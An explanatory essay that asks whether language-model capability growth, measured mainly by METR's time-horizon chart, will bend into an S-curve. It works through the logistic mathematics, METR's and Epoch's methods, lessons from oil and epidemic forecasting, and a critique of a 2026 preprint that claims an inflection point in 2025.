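# Will AI progress follow an S-curve? Forecasting an inflection point in language model reasoning

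## What is an S-curve, and what would an inflection point in AI progress be?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly since 2019, and forecasters disagree about how to extend the trend. Some extrapolate from past measurements. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox extrapolates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. If the trend continues, AI will complete tasks that take a person a week by 2028, a month by 2029, and a year by 2031. Others answer that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies more cautiously that nobody knows whether the curves will keep going.

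Much of the argument concerns one chart, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over it for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up. The claim that progress will follow an S-curve is almost certainly right about the very long run, since nothing physical doubles for ever. But it is incomplete as a forecast because it doesn't specify the height of the ceiling or when the curve will start to bend towards it. Six more doublings before the bend would multiply today's level by 64.

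### The logistic curve and its doubling time

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here t is time and h is the quantity that is growing, such as the length of task an AI can complete. K is the ceiling, which h approaches but does not pass. The early growth rate is r. While h is far below K, it grows almost exactly in proportion to exp(rt) and doubles every ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. The midpoint t0 is the date when h reaches half the ceiling, because the exponential term then equals 1 and the formula reduces to K/2. A later t0 shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape.

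The reason for the bend lies in the curve's rate of change:

dh/dt = r h (1 - h/K)

Bacteria in a dish are the usual example. The bracket is the share of room left in the dish. While the dish is nearly empty, the bracket is close to 1 and the colony grows in proportion to its size. As the dish fills, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth shrinks with it. Dividing both sides by h gives the proportional growth rate, r(1 - h/K), which falls from the start on a logistic curve instead of staying constant as it does under exponential growth, though at first the fall is too small to notice.

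The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. On a logistic curve it therefore equals the early doubling time divided by (1 - h/K). With an early doubling time of 4 months, the figures come out like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of r | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 100% | 4 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months |
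| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 25% | 16 months |

These doubling times reflect the growth rate at a single moment. A quantity at 75% of its ceiling will never double, in 16 months or later, because the ceiling is only a third higher. The slowdown is also gentle for a long time. In this example, h takes about 12.7 months to climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, compared with 9.3 months at the early pace.

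An S-curve's inflection point is where it stops steepening and starts to flatten. On a logistic curve, the amount that h gains each month, r h (1 - h/K), is largest when h equals K/2, so the inflection point lies at half the ceiling. By then the doubling time is twice its early value. (On the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve, the inflection point lies at about 37% of the ceiling.) Progress does not look stalled at the inflection point, because monthly gains are at their peak. But a quantity on a logistic curve has less than one doubling left after that point. If the length of task that AI can complete went through a logistic inflection point at 16 hours, it would never exceed 32 hours.

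### How the curves look on a chart

On a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, exponential growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. The early part of a logistic curve looks the same. Superexponential growth, whose doubling time keeps getting shorter, looks similar but rises even more steeply.

A logarithmic axis separates them better. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. METR's chart is usually drawn this way, and as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, a straight line on it means exponential progress. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Superexponential growth bends upwards, while a logistic curve starts almost straight and gradually flattens until it is level. The logistic curve's inflection point is where its slope has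 fallen to half its starting value, but nothing visible marks that point on the chart.

Superexponential growth also has limits. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months. No real quantity can grow that way, so any real trend must eventually depart from such a curve.

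### Two meanings of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve's slope stops increasing and starts decreasing, or the reverse. In the debate about S-curves, the term means the point where the curve starts to flatten. Journalists and company executives often use it to mean nearly the opposite, a moment when a trend becomes steeper, which is more clearly called an "upward break".

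Fox describes an upward break in METR's chart during 2024, when new models rose above the old trend line and the doubling time fell from around 7 months to around 3.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 online essay, estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which corresponds to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. It also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once one kind of training takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing.

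That predicted slowdown could happen without a ceiling. A trend can stay exponential with a longer but constant doubling time, whereas the doubling time keeps lengthening as a trend approaches a ceiling. This difference matters for any claim that progress has "turned", as some critics already say of the trend in task length.

In language model reasoning, people ask whether models trained to reason caused an upward break in progress, and whether the gains from this training have now begun to flatten.

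### Base models and reasoning models

A language model begins by learning to predict text. Its developers feed it enormous quantities of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at guessing what comes next. The result is a base model. A reasoning model has gone through further training that makes it work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. (Lee gives that title to the full version, o1, which followed in December.)

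Much of the further training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, the computer marks the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. A reasoning model can also use more computing power on a hard question by working through more steps, so developers can now put computing power into answering questions as well as into training.

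*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that developers had trained all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. It reported the most striking results where answers are easy to verify. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

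### METR's 50% time horizon

Scores on a fixed exam are a poor way to look for a bend in AI progress, because they cannot pass 100% and must eventually flatten as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from chemistry to law, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the exam itself prevents models from scoring much above 93% without cheating.

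METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Writing special code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

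The times for the longer tasks come mostly from skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. METR staff timed themselves on the very short tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Co-author David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that this keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half.

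When a task has no reliable human completion time, the researchers estimate one, which is common for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

Next, an AI model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, with tools that let it run commands and write code. A program scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success or a failure. For each model separately, METR then runs a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on some other quantity. Here the other quantity is the logarithm of task length. In the version that METR (2026) set out in March, the chance of success on a task of length t is

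p = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(log h - log t)))

The regression finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. Tasks in groups of very similar tasks get less weight, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the logarithms cancel and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a p of 0.8. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 1, and so about a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

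This curve has the same mathematical form as the S-curve of growth, but it describes a single model across tasks of different lengths, so it has no bearing on whether progress over time will flatten. To measure the trend over time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour "time horizon" refers to tasks that take a human two hours; when the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had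 mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is more like a new hire or a freelancer than an employee who already knows the project. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

METR keeps changing the suite as models become too capable for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America reported that the update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than any in the original suite.

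### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale of capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have taken all the same tests, so the method relies on tests that models have in common. Suppose two models both took test B, the weaker one also took an easy test A, and the stronger one also took a hard test C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, which in turn shows how much harder C is than A.

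Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-α(C - D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that fit all the known scores at once. This is close to item response theory, the statistics that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. METR borrowed from the same theory, but it takes difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the AI scores alone.

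For a hypothetical benchmark with an α of 0.2, the formula gives scores of 12% for a model 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% for one level with it, and 88% for one 10 points above it. Another 10 points of capability raise the score only to 98%. The score has nearly levelled off even though capability rose by as much as before, and a harder benchmark would show the gain.

The fit doesn't determine the units, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The index has no maximum. It also has no natural zero, so a "doubling" of the ECI would be meaningless, and the useful signal is a change in its slope. Epoch intends a 10-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. However,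 Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any existing measure of AI capability has such even units, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI.

When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that relation holds, the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Exponential growth in task length then appears on the ECI as a straight line. Under logistic growth, the curve gradually flattens, and its slope has already fallen to half its early value when task length reaches its inflection point.

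## Can an inflection point be recognised before it has passed?

Forecasters usually cannot recognise an inflection point in advance from the curve alone. Measurements taken well below the ceiling show how fast a quantity is growing, but give very little information about where the growth will end. Forecasters of oil production and epidemics have had this problem for decades, and it is just as severe for the trend in task length. An inflection point is much easier to recognise shortly after it has passed, or when forecasters have an independent reason to expect a particular ceiling.

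### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Let E be the level that a quantity on a logistic curve would have reached by growing exponentially at its early rate. Then

h = E(1 - h/K)

The logistic curve therefore falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point, where the quantity is one doubling behind the exponential.

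Suppose that AI can complete 16-hour tasks today. If the ceiling were 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the curve would lie 10% below the exponential it followed at first. If the ceiling were 16,000 hours, about eight years of work, the curve would lie 0.1% below. To tell these futures apart, a forecaster would need to measure the horizon to within a few per cent and also know the early growth rate precisely. But the forecaster has to estimate that rate from the same data, and a slightly faster rate with a low ceiling gives nearly the same early curve as a slightly slower rate with a high one.

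The error in METR's measurements is often a factor of two in either direction. Lee points out that for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The trend is steadier than any single estimate because all the models attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error, but a 10% shortfall would still be very hard to see.

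There is also little time to notice a slowdown. This table continues the example of a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 4 months:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Average doubling time over the past year | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 26.5 months |
| 10% | 4.2 months | 12.7 months |
| 25% | 4.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | None |

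At 10% of the ceiling, perfect measurements over the past year would show an average doubling time of 4.2 months instead of 4, and the inflection point would be about 13 months away. At the inflection point, the past year's average is 5.5 months, although the current doubling time is already 8 months, because the average includes the faster growth earlier in the year.

These figures assume that the curve is logistic, which makes the problem look easier than it is. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, so perfect measurements at three dates would be enough to calculate its ceiling. Other S-curves give no early sign of slowing. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues describe one that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Before that point, versions with different ceilings are identical, so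 no number of perfect measurements could tell them apart. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to such data would still get a figure for the ceiling, but it would come from the choice of formula.

Real processes can behave like this when the early cases differ from the later ones. The first people to buy a new technology may be unlike the majority who buy it later, in which case early sales can't be used to estimate the size of the eventual market. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large group that differed in immunity and incubation period. Case counts in the two epidemics were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. AI progress could follow a similar pattern if models first master the tasks that best suit their training and the remaining tasks are different.

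### What happened when forecasters fitted S-curves

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure how much of a curve a forecaster needs to see. When the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was less than 20%, with 90% confidence. That is a fairly good result, but a logistic curve that is halfway to its ceiling has already reached its inflection point. METR's estimates are also much less accurate than 10%.

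With less data, the errors tend to be underestimates. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) drew on at least 15,000 fits to real data to warn that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noise makes this bias worse. Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times, weighting the data points differently each time, and keep the fit with the highest ceiling. Even with this correction, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

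Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias when they repeatedly refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic. Until the true inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. The two errors are the same, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to any noisy, still-growing trend should therefore half expect the fit to put the inflection point near the present date. If the current horizon were 16 hours, the fitted ceiling would tend to be around 32 hours. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the limits on growth take effect early.

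Past forecasts show how large the errors from this bias can be. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters predicted an imminent peak for decades while production kept rising, even though they had plenty of data and good reason to think oil was finite. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would infect about 14 million people worldwide in total. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

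Outside knowledge can improve these forecasts. An epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, and an exam score cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster can at least judge how much growth is still possible. Knowing the growth rate also helps. Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, the last of them at 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 88% of the true ceiling when the growth rate was unknown and 104% when they supplied it. However, these averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the test allowed only ceilings between zero and twice the true value and treated them all as equally likely at the outset. A forecaster who learned nothing from the data would therefore have averaged 100%. Task length has no agreed maximum, and nobody has an independent measurement of its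 early growth rate.

Better data would not solve the whole problem. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain with daily case counts up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the national lockdown began. The model matched the past well, and growth had visibly slowed. Yet it gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak and a 74% chance that it would merely slow the spread. The peak came around 18 April. The forecast was not necessarily bad, since events with a 26% chance happen about a quarter of the time, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the data ended.

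The curve bent in both of these possible futures. In one, growth kept slowing until the epidemic peaked, while in the other it settled into a slower exponential. A bend in METR's trend would be ambiguous in the same way.

Castro and colleagues tested whether poor data were to blame by generating perfect data from their own model, with settings under which the epidemic escapes control. The fit still produced a wide range of possible trajectories and gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. The same arithmetic applies to AI, because under exponential growth of any kind a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast.

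Turning points become visible soon after they pass, if measurements are frequent. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* concludes that case counts could have revealed the three turning points in Toronto's 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. The last one fell on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave an estimated maximum of 223 cases, and data up to 29 May gave 271, but from 2 June the estimate settled at about 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports a similar pattern for Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, where estimates of the epidemic's final size settled once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

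Leading AI models arrive far less often than daily case counts. The SARS delays of about a week correspond to about seven daily counts. METR's data of January 2026 included only 11 models that had set a record since 2023, and at that pace seven more would take over a year and a half. In that time, a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 4 months would go from its inflection point to more than 95% of its ceiling. Developers now release models more often, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that METR's trend could be well past an inflection point before the data showed it clearly.

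### Four curves through METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, tests this by fitting four curves of different shapes to METR's records of success and failure for models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

The essay combines METR's two steps, estimating each model's horizon and fitting a line through the horizons, in a single statistical model based on item response theory. The chance that an AI succeeds on a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty, using the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. The random amount is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times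 as long.

Ability depends on a model's release date, again with some random variation, and the four curves are four versions of this dependence. Since ability is measured on the same scale as the logarithm of task length, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in task length. The quadratic curve allows growth to accelerate, the power-law curve can bend either way, and the saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow that range. The forecasts for the 50% time horizon are:

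| Shape of the curve | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
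| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The author compared the curves by how well each predicted observations left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to favour any of them, and their predicted probabilities had the same average squared error, 0.067. A curve on which AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon therefore fits the past about as well as three on which it does so by late 2028. Choosing between them requires information from outside the data. The author also tried a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

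The data give some evidence of which way the trend bends. The power-law curve could have shown growth slower than exponential, but the best fits showed acceleration. The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The early part of a slowdown would fit inside that interval, because the logistic curve that starts with a 4-month doubling time has slowed only to 4.4 months at 10% of its ceiling.

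The essay treats the human working times as exact, which makes its intervals too narrow. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), added this uncertainty to METR's own analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

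METR staff replied to the essay on LessWrong. One pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The author then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores were even closer together, within about 3 points, but the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

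The other exchange concerned METR's 80% horizons, which the essay had called about ten times too long. The author argued that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty for their length, and that the chance of success on a randomly chosen task is lower because unusually hard tasks reduce it more than unusually easy ones raise it. METR staff answered that their curve already reflects this spread, since they fit it to all the tasks of each length. For the newest model at the time, the essay's method gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The author conceded that the essay had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the essay's horizons were so short because its method treated rough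 guesses of human working time as real measurements.

This dispute matters much more for what AI can do reliably today than for the shape of the trend. With random tasks instead of average ones, the 80% horizon reaches one month about a year later on the two accelerating curves and 20 months later on the linear one. Using random tasks does not make any of the four curves fit better than the others.

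Newer models have not made the choice much easier, because they are close to the limit of what METR's 2026 suite can measure. When METR tested how much its results depended on its analysis in March 2026, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Correcting for noise in the human times cut it by 36%, but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Because this correction lowers mainly the newest points, it makes the trend look as if it is starting to flatten. A logistic curve is also 36% below the exponential it initially follows when it reaches 36% of its ceiling. METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere between 0% and 60%. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

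### What the data can rule out

A single logistic curve in task length cannot account for the whole period since 2019. The doubling time on such a curve can only get longer, but the one METR measured has become shorter. METR put it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the period since 2023, and 89 days for the period since 2024. The exact figures depend on the choice of tasks, but the doubling time also fell on METR's older suite, from 165 days for the period since 2023 to 109 days for the period since 2024.

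Part of this fall may come from how METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But the fast pace continued. METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 3.7 months. Both estimates are noisy, but the easy stretch cannot explain this growth because it happened above 30 minutes.

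A shortening doubling time is still compatible with some S-curves. The saturating curve in the LessWrong essay is S-shaped in ability, and therefore in the logarithm of task length. On METR's logarithmic chart, such a curve gets steeper before it flattens, so its doubling time shortens and then lengthens. Its inflection point would be visible on the chart as the point where the line is steepest.

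A new logistic curve could also have begun on top of an older one. While the new curve was small, most of the growth would come from the old one, and the combined doubling time would shorten as the new, faster curve began to dominate. Toronto's SARS outbreak followed a similar pattern, with a second wave after the first had levelled off. Korenblit, a data science student who followed up on the LessWrong essay, fitted a line with one bend to METR's data and found the bend in early 2024, with a much steeper slope after it. In the combination of bent and straight lines that predicted best, the bent line received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". The timing fits the explanation in *METR Time Horizons*, which attributes the faster growth to a temporary boost from reinforcement learning.

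If a new curve began in 2024, METR's older measurements describe the previous curve and provide no information about the new ceiling. Forecasters would have less than three years of data on the current curve, all of it from a period when growth was still fast.

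## Did the trend in task length pass its inflection point in 2025?

The trend in task length probably did not pass its inflection point in 2025. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a February preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best published case that it did. The paper fits an S-curve to METR's estimates and finds an inflection point on 6 June 2025. By May 2026, METR had published estimates for two newer models, both far above that curve's ceiling.

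### One S-curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that were among the most capable when they came out, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, but Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, choosing the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint that minimized the average squared error. On their curve, all the progress since o1-preview in September 2024 falls on the nearly straight middle stretch, where the horizon grows by about the same amount every month.

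A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of the inflection point determines the height of the ceiling. On its original task suite, METR estimated task lengths of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted ceiling must therefore be about double these estimates, or 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would already have reached more than 80% of that ceiling.

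The data contain a hint of a slowdown. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5 in August, the horizon rose from 56 to 138 minutes, or about 15 minutes a month. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it rose by only 35 minutes, or about 10 a month. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the second increase would have been about 60 minutes.

But the hint of a slowdown depended on a single model, whose 95% interval ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month, and METR estimated its task length at 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that figure on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the preprint, but Ge and colleagues' list leaves the model out. If Opus 4.5 is used as the endpoint, the gain after GPT-5 is about 40 minutes a month instead of 10, and the slowdown disappears.

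The estimate for Opus 4.5 is not a firm endpoint either. Its interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, and in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), a co-author of the original paper said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Neither model's estimate was enough by itself to show which way the trend was bending.

Ge and colleagues present their result as a correction to METR. They write that METR's paper put the inflection point of a fitted S-curve far in the future. The paper's current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), states more cautiously that, without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

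A logistic curve can pass very close to the points, so it is confusing that METR calls it "a poor fit" on its website. The problem, as METR goes on to explain, is that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Replacing one model from November 2025 with another is enough to have this effect.

### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

In the second half of the preprint, Ge and colleagues argue that there is reason to expect a slowdown, because METR's exponential trend comes from two successive technologies. Base models improved exponentially until about 2023, as developers used more data and built larger models, and then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. Training for reasoning kept overall progress going. But technologies tend to improve fastest when they are new, so the gains from reasoning should slow as well. On this view, anyone who extends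 METR's line is assuming that another breakthrough will arrive in time to replace reasoning.

Their formula for the time horizon is

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b is base capability and r is reasoning capability. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and only the base term remains. If base capability alone gave a horizon of 20 minutes and γ₂ · r were 4, reasoning would raise the horizon to 100 minutes.

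Ge and colleagues multiply the two terms because reasoning depends on a strong base model and boosts what that model can do. They also prove a theorem about how a product of staggered S-curves grows. They estimate all the unknowns together from METR's records of success and failure on individual tasks.

The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve gives projections similar to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then starts to level off.

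The second model undermines the first model's date of June 2025. A curve that keeps pace with an exponential until mid-2026 is still getting steeper in 2025, so its overall inflection point cannot come that June. The same authors therefore got two dates, about a year apart, from the same 15 language models.

Neither component's date has much direct support. The last four models on the list, released from April 2025 onwards, are all reasoning models, so the data contain no later measurement of a base model on its own. The estimate that base capability levelled off therefore depends on how the formula divides the gains between its two terms. The inflection point for reasoning was more than six months in the future when the data ended, and forecasts made before the inflection point failed in the simulated epidemics of Sandberg and colleagues.

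### Why the errors are not comparable

Ge and colleagues compare their curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimates. The errors are in squared minutes, so their square roots give a rough typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
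| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Success or failure on each task | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Success or failure on each task | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Success or failure on each task | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve's squared error in the table is one-twelfth that of METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. The error is measured in minutes, and only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise it. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential.

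Squaring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for every model. For the first GPT-4, with a horizon of 5.4 minutes, the error is 1.1 minutes, or 1.2 when squared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, the error is 34.6 minutes, or 1,197 when squared. The newest model counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4, and the four models released from April 2025 onwards account for more than 90% of the total squared error for all 15. METR's exponential would get its score of 339.9 if it were 36 minutes too low for each of those four models and fitted the other 11 perfectly. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts the same for every model.

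The errors in the preprint depend heavily on what each model was fitted to. The two-part S-curve model becomes the single S-curve when γ₂ is zero, so its error would be equal or lower if both were fitted to the same target. Its error is instead seven times as large. Similarly, the model with two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a limiting case, yet its error is eight times as large. Because the more flexible model in each pair contains the simpler one, gaps of this size cannot be evidence about the shape of progress.

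The fairest comparison in the table is between the two-part models that use S-curves and those that use exponentials, because they have the same number of parameters and the same target. The S-curves score far better, but the score is calculated on the data used for the fit and depends mostly on a few language models from 2025.

Fitting the raw minutes has some merit, because a forecaster cares most about the latest models, and a line that runs well below them is a bad place to start. METR's logarithmic fit explains 98% of the variation, but a modest bend in the last few months would barely change that figure, because the horizon had grown several-thousand-fold since 2019.

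On balance, the logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The single S-curve typically misses the measurements by only 5 minutes, even though the 95% interval for the last measurement is 330 minutes wide, so the curve is probably fitting some of the noise.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They call the comparison of errors "not fair" and say that the extra parameters make the comparison with METR's curve less than rigorous. They also say that they still need to do substantial work to validate their assumption that base and reasoning capability multiply, and that their two components leave out other sources of progress. They say they aim to offer a plausible alternative and to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They don't present their curves as a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued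 exponential growth plausible too.

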